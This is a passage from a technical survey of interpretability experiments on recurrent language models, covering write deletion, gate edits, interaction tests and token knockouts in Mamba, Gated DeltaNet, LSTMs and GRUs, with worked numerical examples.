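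The matrix shape of the atoms also seems to matter less than expected. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the leading rank-1 part of its reconstruction. On the Qwen3.5 head, this did about as well as the matrix atoms (91.36% against 91.25%). In Mamba-2, the matrix atoms did better, winning 82.85% of comparisons in an earlier sample against 76.30% for the ordinary SAE.

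Other failures are harder to explain by long memory. At one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion in 48% of 600 cases, although the dictionary reconstructed the states well. In RWKV-7, another recurrent language model with matrix states, atoms beat deletion in 45.3% of 6,591 cases, which doesn't fit Young's conclusion that learned atoms beat deletion across the population in that model.

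Individual atoms are not stable either. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match. The replacement results may therefore support a claim about a kind of write, but it would be risky to treat any one atom as a natural part of the network.

### From a write to a word score

Young also derived a formula for how an added write changes the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Suppose an experimenter adds $\varepsilon v w^\top$ to the state at step $t_0$, where $v$ is the value and $w$ the key under which it is stored. By the propagation rule for Gated DeltaNet, after one more token with decay $\alpha$, writing strength $\beta$ and key $k$, this change becomes

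$$\alpha\,\varepsilon\, v w^\top(I-\beta kk^\top) = \alpha\,\varepsilon\, v\,\bigl(w - \beta\,(w\cdot k)\,k\bigr)^\top$$

Young's formula drops the erasure term, $\beta(w\cdot k)k$, on the grounds that most later keys barely overlap with $w$. Only the product of the decays is left, and the query at step $t$ reads

$$\delta o_t \approx \varepsilon\,(\alpha_{t_0+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,(w\cdot q_t)\,v$$

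Each possible next token $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, and its logit depends on how well the final residual stream matches that vector. If the later layers passed $v$ on unchanged, apart from its size, the change in the logit would be

$$\Delta\ell_y \approx \varepsilon\, G\,(w\cdot q_t)\,(v\cdot u_y)$$

where $G$ combines the decays with everything that happens to the signal after the readout. (Young's derivation writes the update one way round and the readout the other, but the result is the same.) The formula explains how a write can survive intact and still have no effect. If the later query is orthogonal to $w$, the middle factor is zero.

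The dropped term is small at each step but can build up. With random keys of 128 numbers and a writing strength of 0.5, the erasure removes on average about 0.4% of the change per token. Over 100 tokens it removes about a third, in addition to the decay. Text that keeps returning to the same key would erase much more. The fitted value of $G$ can absorb some of this loss.

Young tested the formula on 50 atoms at four sizes, with 500 prompts for each combination. The median $R^2$, the share of the variation in the logits that the formula accounts for, was 0.98. But Young estimated $G$ from the measured effects by least squares instead of calculating it from the gates. The result therefore supports the formula's other factors but is much weaker evidence about whether one could predict the size of an effect in advance. It also applies to the tokens with the highest predicted probability, and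 $R^2$ was about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

In another experiment, Young did try to predict the effect in advance. For each target word, he used a formula to calculate a direction that should raise the word's logit, then wrote that direction into the state at one position. In 2,000 trials the logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the pooled $R^2$ was −0.06, so guessing the average change every time would have been slightly more accurate. The formula also had a negative $R^2$ in Mamba-2 and in the head of Qwen3.5-4B where replacement had failed. In the smaller Qwen model, then, it predicts the sign of an effect reasonably well but its size poorly.

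To change the model's generated text, Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, each time at three times the norm of the model's own write. Target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared within 20 tokens in all 300 trials, up from 33.3%. In 900 trials with much lower-ranked words, the target never appeared. The same method had no effect in Mamba-2. Large, repeated writes can evidently control the output in one model, but they far exceed what a single token normally adds.

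Removing a natural write has subtler effects. Young took an atom called F412 and found that "space" was the word whose probability fell most when the model's write was missing. Deleting the write at 150 positions where F412 was active lowered the word's probability by a median of about 11%. Some drop was expected because Young chose the word for that reason. The word also typically ranked only about 68,000th before the deletion. Adding F412 at 150 other positions, at up to four times its usual size, had no significant effect on the word. The surrounding text seems to determine whether the same content has an effect.

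### A missing write and a wrong write

On a set of 20 passages, deleting writes raised the model's prediction error by 0.005 bits per token. Random writes of equal norm raised it by 0.226 bits, about 45 times as much. Deletion tests whether the model's predictions depend on the write, while a random write also tests whether wrong content in the state disrupts them. The two results therefore should not be averaged into one estimate of how important the writes are.

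Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the same distinction for ablations in general, between the loss of information and *spoofing*, in which the replacement misleads the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this in the small transformer GPT-2, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the effect was only 11.1% as large as with zero ablation and 17.7% as large as with resample ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the choice of replacement.

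A recurrent layer gives a wrong write more opportunities to do harm. A random key and a query of 128 numbers typically overlap by about 0.09, so a random write can add a little irrelevant content to almost every later readout until it fades. A deleted write adds nothing. Zero is also a more natural replacement here than in many other places, because the layer itself writes almost nothing when $\beta_t$ is close to zero. (In that case it also erases almost nothing.)

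A small deletion effect doesn't show that the write is useless. The 0.005 bits is an average over all tokens, including many whose prediction never depended on the missing content, so it hides larger effects at some positions. Where a typical atom was active, deleting the write changed the model's top choice for the next token in 63% to 70% of cases.

The model may also have the same information elsewhere. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen3.5 design as three recurrent layers followed by one layer of full attention, which can look up earlier tokens directly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers in such hybrid models build the query that attention uses for retrieval, and that larger models spread this work over several blocks. Deleting one write from one head could therefore have little effect even if the model relies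 heavily on writes of that kind.

### Writes that also erase

So far, "deleting the write" has meant deleting $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$. That leaves the delta rule's erasure in place. For example, suppose a head has the value 4 stored under a key, and a new token with that key has the value 10. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$, the erasure leaves $0.9\cdot 0.5\cdot 4 = 1.8$ and the token adds 5:

| Edit | Value now stored under the key |
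|---|---|
| none | 6.8 |
| remove the added term, keep the erasure | 1.8 |
| remove the erasure, keep the added term | 8.6 |
| remove both, by setting $\beta=0$ | 3.6 |

"No write" could mean either 1.8 or 3.6, and the difference matters most when a token repeats something already in memory. If the new value is 3.6 instead of 10, the unedited result is 3.6. Setting $\beta=0$ also gives 3.6, so the write appears redundant. Removing only the added term gives 1.8, so the write appears necessary, but only because the token has already cleared half of the old entry.

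Young's comparison between atom, deletion and random write is still fair, because the erasure is the same in all three. But in the deletion condition, a token erases memory to make room for new content and then stores nothing. This may do more damage than leaving the memory unchanged, which would make it easier for an atom to outperform deletion.

Gated DeltaNet-2, the design by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, makes the two parts separately adjustable. With the state written the same way round as before, its update is

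$$S_t = S_{t-1}D_t\bigl(I-(b_t\odot k_t)k_t^\top\bigr) + (w_t\odot v_t)k_t^\top$$

$D_t$ applies a separate decay to each key channel, $b_t$ controls the erasure and $w_t$ controls the addition. Here $w_t$ gates the value, whereas in Young's formula it is the stored key. Setting $w_t=0$ removes the new content and keeps the erasure, and setting $b_t=0$ does the reverse. Setting both to zero leaves only the decay, as if the token had not written to the memory.

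Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the value of erasure by training a model without it. They kept the gates but let the layer only add to its decayed memory. The model remained competitive at ordinary language modelling, but its accuracy was 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 percentage points lower on three tests of retrieving items from long texts full of distractors. This is evidence that erasure helps a network learn to use a crowded memory. This comparison can't replace an intervention on a trained model, because a network trained without erasure may have learned to store things differently.

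Li, Zhang and colleagues let a token erase under a different key from the one it writes to. Their layer computes an erase direction $e_t$ and clears some of the content there before the usual delta update. A token can therefore delete content even when $\beta_t=0$, so removing its whole contribution also requires switching off this extra erasure.

They also intervened on the erase direction in a trained model. They replayed the sequence of states with the same gates, replaced $e_t$ with other directions, and measured how much the erase step changed the current readout:

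| Erase direction | Change relative to the readout |
|---|---|
| learned | 0.064 |
| taken from another head | 0.115 |
| random | 0.143 |
| same as the write key | 0.223 |

The learned direction disturbs the current readout least, which fits the idea that it removes content the model isn't using at that moment. But this effect is local. To show that the model removes outdated content, an experimenter would have to follow the change to later tokens, where that content could have interfered with an answer.

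### Changing a name at the input to the recurrence

A replacement can also test what a write means, if the experimenter predicts how it should change the answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this in Mamba-370M, on the same task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They tried to change the name that layer 39 stores by editing the input to its recurrence.

Because the layer's convolution delays each name by one token, they had to edit the token after the name. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same shift in the smaller Mamba-130M and also traced it to the convolution. In these models, a researcher who edits the write at the name itself could easily conclude that the layer doesn't store the name.

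Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the input to the recurrence just after each name in a large set of prompts. They averaged these inputs separately for each name and each of the five places where a name can occur, using 50 to 100 examples per average. They then tried two edits. One replaced the whole input with the average for another name. The other exchanged only the part that the averages attribute to the name:

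$$x' = x - \mu_{\text{old name}} + \mu_{\text{new name}}$$

Replacing the whole input worked adequately. Subtracting and adding worked better, giving the new name a higher logit than the old one in more than 95% of cases. This edit keeps the input's other information about the sentence, which full replacement discards. The score compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how often the new name became the model's top choice overall.

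The averages also worked across the first three places. For instance, an average for "John" as the first name in a prompt could replace "Mary" as the third. Either layer 39 doesn't store the order of these names, or the model can do the task even when the order is wrong. The fourth and fifth places were much less compatible with the first three. Names there are repeats, and the task depends on telling repeated names from the one that occurs only once.

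The convolution in layer 39 can't make this distinction. One of its four weights is always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in training, so it reaches back only two tokens. Within that range, the words around the third and fifth names look the same. Layer 39 must therefore receive the information that the name is a repeat from an earlier layer.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take the success of subtracting one average and adding another as evidence that the recurrence represents names linearly. Their result supports this for the input $x_t$, but the write is not linear in $x_t$. Mamba also computes $B_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from $x_t$, and multiplies all three to get the write. Doubling the input would quadruple the write even if the step size stayed the same. Exchanging two averages in the input therefore does not exchange two fixed pieces of content in the state.

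For the same reason, the new input can change not only the write but also how much of the old state the layer keeps at that token and what it reads out there. An experimenter could isolate the write by holding $\bar A_t$ and $C_t$ at their values from the original run and letting only $\bar B_t x_t$ change. Holding $\bar B_t$ fixed as well would test whether the new name works when the layer writes it in the old name's direction and at the old strength.

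## What does changing a gate show?

Editing a gate leaves the old memory and the incoming content as they were. It changes the rule that combines them or, with an output gate, the rule for reading the result. Suppose an experimenter changes an LSTM's forget gate at step $t$ from $f_t$ to $f_t'$ and nothing else at that step. The edited cell minus the original one is

$$(f_t' c_{t-1} + i_t g_t) - (f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t) = (f_t' - f_t)\,c_{t-1}$$

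The write cancels, so the effect depends on what the cell already held. For example, lowering the gate from 0.9 to 0.5 has these effects:

| Cell before the edit | Kept at 0.9 | Kept at 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The same edit does nothing when the memory is empty, so a null result could mean either that the network doesn't need the gate or that the gate had nothing to preserve at that step. Averaging can also hide an effect. If a unit stores a plural subject as 1 and a singular one as −1, the average change over a balanced set of sentences is zero, even though in every sentence the edit removed 44% of what the unit would have kept.

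*The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) derives the same dependence for very small changes, showing that the gradient at a forget gate is the gradient at the cell multiplied by the previous cell. For changes to the input of the sigmoid that produces the gate, the gradient is also multiplied by $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the gate's value. Adding 1 to that input moves a gate at 0.5 to 0.73, but a gate at 0.99 only to 0.996. A gate that is nearly fully open can therefore look unimportant when an experimenter slightly changes its input, even if closing it would erase the memory.

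If editing a forget gate changes the answer, the answer depended on how much the network kept at that step. The same gate could preserve a name in one text and a number in another. Fan and colleagues have some indirect evidence that networks learn retention rules that can apply to different tokens. Their GRUs and LSTMs had to compare two informative tokens at opposite ends of a sequence. On long sequences they reached only about 50% accuracy, but this rose to roughly 90% or more when 20% of the training examples had both tokens near the end. When only one group of tokens appeared in these easier examples, accuracy also improved for another group, though by less. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the gates but didn't edit them to check, so other shared weights may have contributed.

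### Gates with more than one job

The LSTM is the easiest network to test because its forget and input gates are separate. Changing the input gate changes the cell state by $(i_t'-i_t)g_t$, which is zero only if $g_t = 0$. Changing the output gate changes $h_t$ by $(o_t'-o_t)\tanh(c_t)$ but does not change the cell state at that step.

Gate edits could test Lakretz and colleagues' account of the units that carry grammatical number. In that account, the singular unit clears its cell at a singular subject, stores the number, protects it from later nouns, and outputs it just before the verb. In "The boy near the cars", closing the forget gate at "near" should therefore erase the number. Opening the input gate at "cars" should write the wrong number, and closing the output gate just before the verb should hide the number without removing it from the cell. Keeping the forget gate open at "boy"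 should matter little if the sentence starts from a blank memory, because there is nothing to clear. These are predictions, not results, because Lakretz and colleagues silenced whole units, not individual gates.

They also found that the input gate stays partly open on the word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, whose second noun determines the number. An experimenter could test this by closing the gate at that word. If they are right, this should harm agreement with "the boy scouts" but not with "the boys near the car".

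A GRU has one update gate for both jobs. In the convention where $z_t$ multiplies the new content, changing it alters the state by

$$(z_t'-z_t)(\tilde h_t-h_{t-1})$$

If the old state is 1, the candidate is 0.2 and the gate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the new state falls from 0.92 to 0.60, because the unit loses 0.4 of old content and gains 0.08 of new content. The edit has no effect if the candidate equals the old state, whatever their size. It does have an effect when the old state is zero, because the unit then writes more of the candidate. Changing the GRU's reset gate, by contrast, has no effect when the old state is zero, and little effect when $z_t$ is so low that the unit mostly ignores the candidate.

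Mamba's step size $\Delta$ also sets keeping and writing together. With a decay rate of 1, the layer keeps $e^{-\Delta}$ of the old state and multiplies the incoming content $B_t x_t$ by $\Delta$:

| Step size | Share of the old state kept | Scale of the write |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1 |

Changing the step size therefore cannot isolate forgetting. Raising $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 1 changes the state by $-0.537\,h_{t-1} + 0.9\,B_t x_t$, and the two terms can cancel. If $h_{t-1} = 1$ and $B_t x_t = 0.597$, the state is about 0.965 before and after the edit, but the current token's share of it rises from 6% to 62%.

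All the numbers in a channel's state also use the same step size, but they can have different decay rates. Raising $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the share kept from 0.990 to 0.905 for a decay rate of 0.1, but from 0.368 to almost nothing for a decay rate of 10.

Holding the step size at zero, which *Sessa* (2026) calls freezing time, leaves the memory unchanged. The paper proves that a Mamba layer's memory fades exponentially if the layer can't keep its step sizes near zero for long stretches. As with Mia and Amini's clock, how much of the memory survives depends on the sum of the intervening step sizes.

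At a decay rate of 1, adding 1 to a single step size reduces the contribution of older content to 37% of what it would have been. Adding 0.1 to each of ten step sizes causes the same reduction but spreads the extra writing over ten tokens. If both edits damage the answer equally, forgetting is the more likely cause.

A more direct method is to change the kept part itself, for instance by raising the underlying decay rates. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these rates stay fixed after training. Raising them increases forgetting and leaves $\Delta_t B_t x_t$ unchanged.

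Gated DeltaNet has separate numbers for decay and writing, but its decay gate still interacts with the erasure. Changing $\alpha_t$ to $\alpha_t'$ alters the state by

$$(\alpha_t'-\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

If $\beta_t=1$, the edit has no effect on the entry under the current key, because the token replaces that entry anyway.

Whether the edit also changes the write depends on which of the two earlier definitions the researcher uses. In the earlier example, with a stored value of 4, a new value of 10 and $\beta_t=0.5$, lowering $\alpha_t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the result from 6.8 to 6.0. If the write is $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, it contributes 5 in both cases. But *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) defines the write as a correction to the decayed memory. The kept value then falls from 3.6 to 2.0 and the correction grows from 3.2 to 4.0, which offsets half of that loss.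 Both definitions give the same result, but the claim that the edit "only changed forgetting" would be true only under the first.

### When the gate and the state both change

Since the gate multiplies the state, its effect changes when the state does. Take a layer with no write at the current step, a gate of 0.9 and an old state of 1:

| | Old state 1 | Old state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
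| Gate 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Changing only the gate lowers the result by 0.4, and changing only the state raises it by 0.9. Adding these effects to the original 0.9 predicts 1.4, but changing both gives 1.0. The difference of −0.4 is the change in the gate multiplied by the change in the state.

The errors get worse over several steps. A state of 1 that passes through four gates of 0.9 arrives as 0.656. Halving any one gate lowers this by 0.328, so adding four such effects would give −0.656, but halving all four gives 0.041. A researcher can't estimate the effect of a sustained gate edit by adding up single-step effects.

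Single edits can also hide the fact that the gate and the state multiply. Suppose a researcher doesn't know the layer's formula. Varying the state $c$ while the gate is 0.9, and varying the gate $f$ while the state is 1, gives results that fit the true formula, $fc$. They fit this one equally well:

$$0.9c + f - 0.9$$

The two formulas differ by $(f-0.9)(c-1)$, which is zero whenever $f$ has its original value of 0.9 or $c$ has its original value of 1. We therefore can't distinguish the formulas by changing only $f$ or only $c$, however many times we do it, but we can with one edit that changes both at once, because the formulas then predict 1.0 and 1.4.

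### What single patches can miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem for pairs of places in a network where one feeds the other. Patching the upstream place usually makes the downstream one recompute. The function that connects them therefore determines which combinations of values the experiment reaches, and which formulas it can distinguish. For idealised connections, they prove when single patches can completely miss a polynomial term:

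| Connection | Lowest degree of a term that single patches can miss |
|---|---|
| straight line (affine) | 2, such as a product of the two values |
| normalization | 5 |
| softmax | none at any degree |
| gated linear attention | none at any degree |

Single patches leave a larger share of the independent terms undetermined as the number of places grows. For straight-line connections and formulas up to degree 3, the share rises from 30.0% with two places to 71.4% with five.

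None of these connections is recurrent. Gated linear attention can run as a recurrent layer, but the connection in the proof doesn't pass state from one time step to the next, so the proof's favourable result doesn't mean that single edits will reveal the product of a gate and a state. In one Mamba layer with fixed text, changing the old state doesn't change the gate, so single edits miss the product completely. In an LSTM, the old state affects the next gate through a sigmoid, so single edits can in principle reveal the product if the experimenter lets the gate respond, but the evidence may be weak.

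Kadu and colleagues measured how weak the evidence from single patches is in trained models. In 185 runs, they patched the outputs of pairs of attention blocks, separately and jointly, and summarized each output as one number. For each run, they used the connection between the two blocks to predict an interaction that single patches would barely detect. The interaction's mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching in 171 runs. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than for 95% of random alternatives. Single patches still gave some evidence, though weak, about every formula the researchers considered.

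| Model | Runs | Runs above the tenfold mark | Recurrent layers in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 111 | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 22 | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 38 | Gated DeltaNet |

Qwen3.5 also has ordinary attention layers, and Kadu and colleagues don't specify which type of layer they patched. Either way, they replaced outputs, so none of the 185 runs tests how a gate and a stored state interact over time.

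They also propose a direct test that needs four runs. For a gate and a state, the researcher measures the output $Y$ with neither changed, with each changed while the other keeps its original value, and with both changed:

$$T = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{state only}} - Y_{\text{gate only}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

In the example above, $T = 1.0 - 1.8 - 0.5 + 0.9 = -0.4$. If $T$ is zero, the gate's effect is the same for both states. In an LSTM, the experimenter must hold the gate fixed in the state-only run, because an ordinary state patch could also change the gate. In a single Mamba layer with fixed text, patching the state doesn't change the gate, so ordinary patching provides every run except the joint one.

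Kadu and colleagues ran this test only on attention heads in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. They changed heads that suppress the repeated name and heads that copy the other name to the output. The interaction was typically 2.62% of a copying head's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. It was also small on 24 new prompts. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too close to the computer's rounding error.

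The researchers also tried to predict $T$ from single patches by fitting a cubic formula. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero, so running the missing combinations is safer than extrapolating to them.

We can infer little about gates from the small result for attention heads. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects are likely to add up. A gate multiplies the state, so its effect depends on the state. In the example, doubling the state doubles the gate's effect from −0.4 to −0.8.

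Yarden and colleagues' phone-number experiment on Mamba-2 already has the layout of a four-run test, with the marker word in place of the state. Accuracy mostly followed the step sizes with either prompt, so $T$ was close to zero. This is consistent with the multiplication, because the product of two changes is small when either is small. Both prompts contained the same list, so the step sizes probably acted on similar stored content.

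### Forcing a GRU's update gate

The confusion direction in DreamerV3's GRU state is at an angle of 88.2 degrees to the 50 directions in which the states vary most. Aadithiyan edited a gate to test an alternative explanation for this angle, that a gate was stuck near one end of its range. If the stuck gate overwrote most of the state at every step, it might push unrelated content into directions with little variation.

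Aadithiyan held the trained model's update gate at fixed values between 0.5 and 0.99. The angle stayed near 90 degrees and changed by only 1.29 degrees across that range. The direction's unusual position therefore doesn't depend on the gate's exact value within this range, or on the gate varying from step to step.

The test is less decisive about overwriting. In Aadithiyan's convention, the gate multiplies the old state, so a value of 0.5 overwrites half of it and 0.99 overwrites 1%. The alternative explanation involves heavy overwriting, which would need gate values near 0, and the test didn't cover those. Forcing the gate after training also can't show whether its behaviour during training shaped the weights that now produce the angle.

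The edit measurably changed the states, which makes the stable angle more informative. Aadithiyan tried to separate two classes of states by overall size alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.971 with the gate at 0.5 to 0.508 with the gate at 0.99. A probe that used the whole state scored 1.000 throughout. The amount of overwriting therefore explains how well size separates the classes, but not why they are separable at all.

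A stable angle also doesn't show that the memory is stable. With the gate at 0.5, direct copying would preserve only 0.1% of a change after ten steps, whereas about half of the edit to the confusion direction survived that long in the normal model. The GRU's candidate can also carry old content forward, because the network computes it from the old state. Repeating the edit with the gate held at 0.5 would show how much of the record depends on direct copying and how much on the candidate.

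### Other gate edits in trained networks

Direct edits to gates in trained recurrent networks seem to be rarer than edits to states and outputs. Among the experiments already described, Yarden and colleagues copied step sizes between runs, and Mia and Amini doubled the forgetting rates in Qwen3.5. Sharma and colleagues patched Mamba's skip gate, which acts only on the layer's output.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) ablated long-memory channels in Mamba-1.4B, an intervention similar to a forget-gate edit, and found that the model recalled early items less well. This suggests that those channels matter for old content. But ablating a channel also removes what it writes and outputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of how the channel retains information.

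Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, edited gates in a trained network that recurs over depth instead of time. The network applies the same transformer block repeatedly and carries an LSTM-style cell from one repeat to the next. Its task is to apply a fixed rule, Rule 30, to a row of 64 zeros and ones, with each repeat producing the next row. (They also studied a version without a forget gate, but they trained it that way from the start.)

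With no edit, the network got 99.67% of rows exactly right at repeat 60, although its training had stopped at 12 repeats. Closing the output gate for a single repeat lowered this to 0% in all five trained copies. The memory was intact, and 93–100% of the digits were correct at the edited repeat. The next repeat went wrong because it computes its row from a stream that now lacked the cell's contribution. A one-time change to an output gate can therefore do lasting damage when the readout feeds back into the computation. The 0% score exaggerates the size of that damage, because errors keep producing further errors under Rule 30, and even one wrong digit would have spoiled the later rows.

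In a separate task, the network had to recall an earlier row after up to 12 or 20 repeats. Kavuncu and Hafez edited the cell only during the final recall step:

| Edit during recall | Rows exactly right, up to 12 repeats | Rows exactly right, up to 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.3% | 67.6% |
| set the cell to zero, then update as usual | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| skip the cell's update | 6.3% | 3.2% |
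| close the output gate | 3.3% | 0.2% |

Skipping the update is the same as setting the forget gate to 1 and the input gate to 0. It preserved the whole memory, yet did far more harm than erasing it by zeroing the cell. After the erasure, the network could still write new content and read it out in the same step, which it evidently needed to do. Skipping the update or closing the output gate also damaged its answers about the current row, which require no memory. Only 75–93% of those digits were correct, compared with 99% after zeroing the cell. The large drops in recall therefore show mainly that the network couldn't run its final step normally, and are little evidence of how much it had stored.

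## Can the influence of one earlier token be cut on its own?

Deleting a write removes a token's content from every later position. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model might use information from "Music" at the final "by", or it might have already gathered what it needs at "is" and "owned". To find out which, a researcher has to cut only the influence of one position on another, an edit known as a *knockout*.

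Cutting the influence of one earlier token is easy in a transformer, because attention computes a separate weight for every pair of tokens. The experimenter sets one score to minus infinity, and its weight becomes zero. A recurrent layer has no such weights. When Mamba reaches the token "by", its state holds all the earlier tokens in one sum.

### Taking the sum apart

Because Mamba's update is linear in the state, the sum can still come apart on paper. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the recurrence from a blank state. For one channel, and without the bypass term $Dx_t$, the output at step $t$ is

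$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} M_{t,s}\,x_s, \qquad M_{t,s} = C_t\,(\bar A_t\cdots\bar A_{s+2}\,\bar A_{s+1})\,\bar B_s$$

The influence of token $s$ on output $t$, written $M_{t,s}$, is the readout at $t$, times all the decays from $s+1$ to $t$, times the write at $s$. These numbers form a table much like a transformer's attention weights, and an experimenter can set one of them to zero.

In the earlier example with a forget gate of 0.9 and writes of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, token 1 contributes 0.81 to the output at step 3 and 0.729 to the output at step 4:

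| Edit | Output at step 3 | Output at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.31 | 1.179 |
| cut token 1 from step 3 | 0.5 | 1.179 |
| delete token 1's write | 0.5 | 0.45 |

No single state at step 3 could produce the middle row's outputs at both steps 3 and 4. An output of 0.5 at step 3 needs a state of 0.5, which would decay to 0.45 at step 4, but an output of 1.179 at step 4 needs a state of 1.31 at step 3. The knockout is a selective readout edit because it leaves token 1 in memory and subtracts 0.81 from the layer's output at step 3. Other positions still receive the token, so a null result doesn't show that the network could do without it.

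The comparison with attention also has limits, because masking one token in attention changes the weights of the others. If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an experimenter masks the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4 so that the weights still add up to 1. Mamba's contributions don't have to add up to a fixed total, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. Mamba-2 is closer to attention because it normalizes the layer's output. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) treats that normalization as a fixed scaling, but actually removing a contribution can change the scale.

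A token can also influence the output without contributing anything to the sum. Suppose token 1 writes 1, and token 2 writes nothing but has a forget gate of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The output at step 2 drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Token 2 caused this drop by lowering the decay factor in token 1's term. Knocking out token 2 removes only its own term, which is already zero, so the output doesn't change.

### What the convolution does to a clean cut

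The $x_s$ in the formula is not token $s$ alone. It comes out of the short convolution, which has already blended the token with the three before it. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the table to the whole layer. In simplified notation, the influence of token $s$'s input to the convolution on the layer's output at $t$ is

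$$H_{t,s} = g_t\sum_{r=s}^{s+3} M_{t,r}\,\sigma_r\,m_{r-s}$$

where $g_t$ is the skip gate, $m_j$ is the convolution's weight for a token $j$ steps back, and $\sigma_r$ is the sigmoid factor inside SiLU at position $r$. (Positions after $t$ drop out.) Token $s$ therefore reaches output $t$ through up to four entries of $M$, and setting $M_{t,s}$ to zero removes only one of them.

If a layer's convolution gives the current token a weight of 0.2 and the previous token a weight of 0.8, then, ignoring other factors, zeroing $M_{t,s}$ removes only a fifth of token $s$'s influence. It also removes the four fifths of token $s-1$'s influence that entered the state at position $s$.

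Trained models do have layers like this, such as layer 39 of Mamba-370M, which has a one-token delay. Wang and colleagues found that when Mamba continues a repeated pattern, the convolution in certain layers merges two neighbouring tokens before the state stores them. An entry of $M$ at such a position covers both tokens, so an experimenter can't cut one token's influence without cutting the other's.

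The convolved input is hard to split by token because it passes through SiLU, which is not additive. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the sum, SiLU gives 1.762. Applied to each contribution separately, it gives 0.731, or 1.462 in total, so the remaining 0.300 cannot be attributed to either token alone. Zimerman and colleagues' formula avoids this gap by holding the sigmoid factor at its original value of 0.881, which assigns 0.881 to each token. But deleting one token lowers the result from 1.762 to 0.731, a drop of 1.031, because the sigmoid factor changes too.

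Pitorro and Treviso measured the gap in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 with 48 layers. They applied SiLU to each token's share separately and compared the total with the true value. The average error per layer was 0.21 in the first third of the network, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. They then trained a version without this SiLU, in which the error is zero. Its translations scored 83.3 on a quality measure, against 83.4 for the original, so this SiLU seems to do little for translation. Even in this version, the split is exact only if the step sizes, $B$ and $C$ are held fixed, and they depend on the text.

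An experimenter who only wants to cut token $s$'s influence on position $t$ doesn't have to separate the routes it takes. They could run the layer a second time with the token's input to the convolution replaced by an average, take the recurrence's output at $t$ from that run, and insert it into the original run at $t$ only. This would remove all four routes, along with the token's effect on the decays, while every other position would receive the token as usual. The two teams that have tried knockouts in Mamba used other designs.

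### Two knockouts

Sharma and colleagues first tried subtracting the single term $M_{t,s}x_s$ in Mamba-2.8B, but the model could often still refer to the token in copying and factual recall tasks. They attributed this to the convolution. They judged that SiLU would make an exact correction hard, so they blocked the token from all later positions instead.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) went back to single pairs of tokens. They set $M_{t,s}$ to zero for links into the last token of the prompt, and argue that this simple method works.

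| | Sharma and colleagues | Endy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | replace the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens | set the recurrence's link between two positions to zero |
| Positions that lose the token | its own and all later ones | the last one only |
| Leak through the convolution | none in the edited layers | through up to three following positions |
| Test set | 700 facts from six relations | 672 facts that every model completed correctly |
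| Layers edited at once | 10 | 9 |
| Mamba models | Mamba-2.8B | three sizes each of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and Falcon-Mamba |

Both teams measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer, and their results agree closely on the depth at which the subject matters. Sharma and colleagues found a marked drop when they blocked the subject in layers 43–48 of 64 (67–75% of the way through the network). Endy and colleagues found that cutting the subject's links to the last token lowered the probability most at a depth of about 70%. The same cut also lowered the probability at similar depths in the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

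Their results for the other words may differ because the two edits cut different links. Sharma and colleagues lowered the probability by up to 50% when they blocked the non-subject tokens, which specify the relation, in early and middle layers. Endy and colleagues found that the Mamba models depended on the relation tokens only in later layers. Sharma and colleagues' edit stops "is" from affecting "owned" as well as "by", while Endy and colleagues' edit cuts only the links into "by". Both results would follow if the relation words combine with one another in early layers and the result reaches the last token in later ones.

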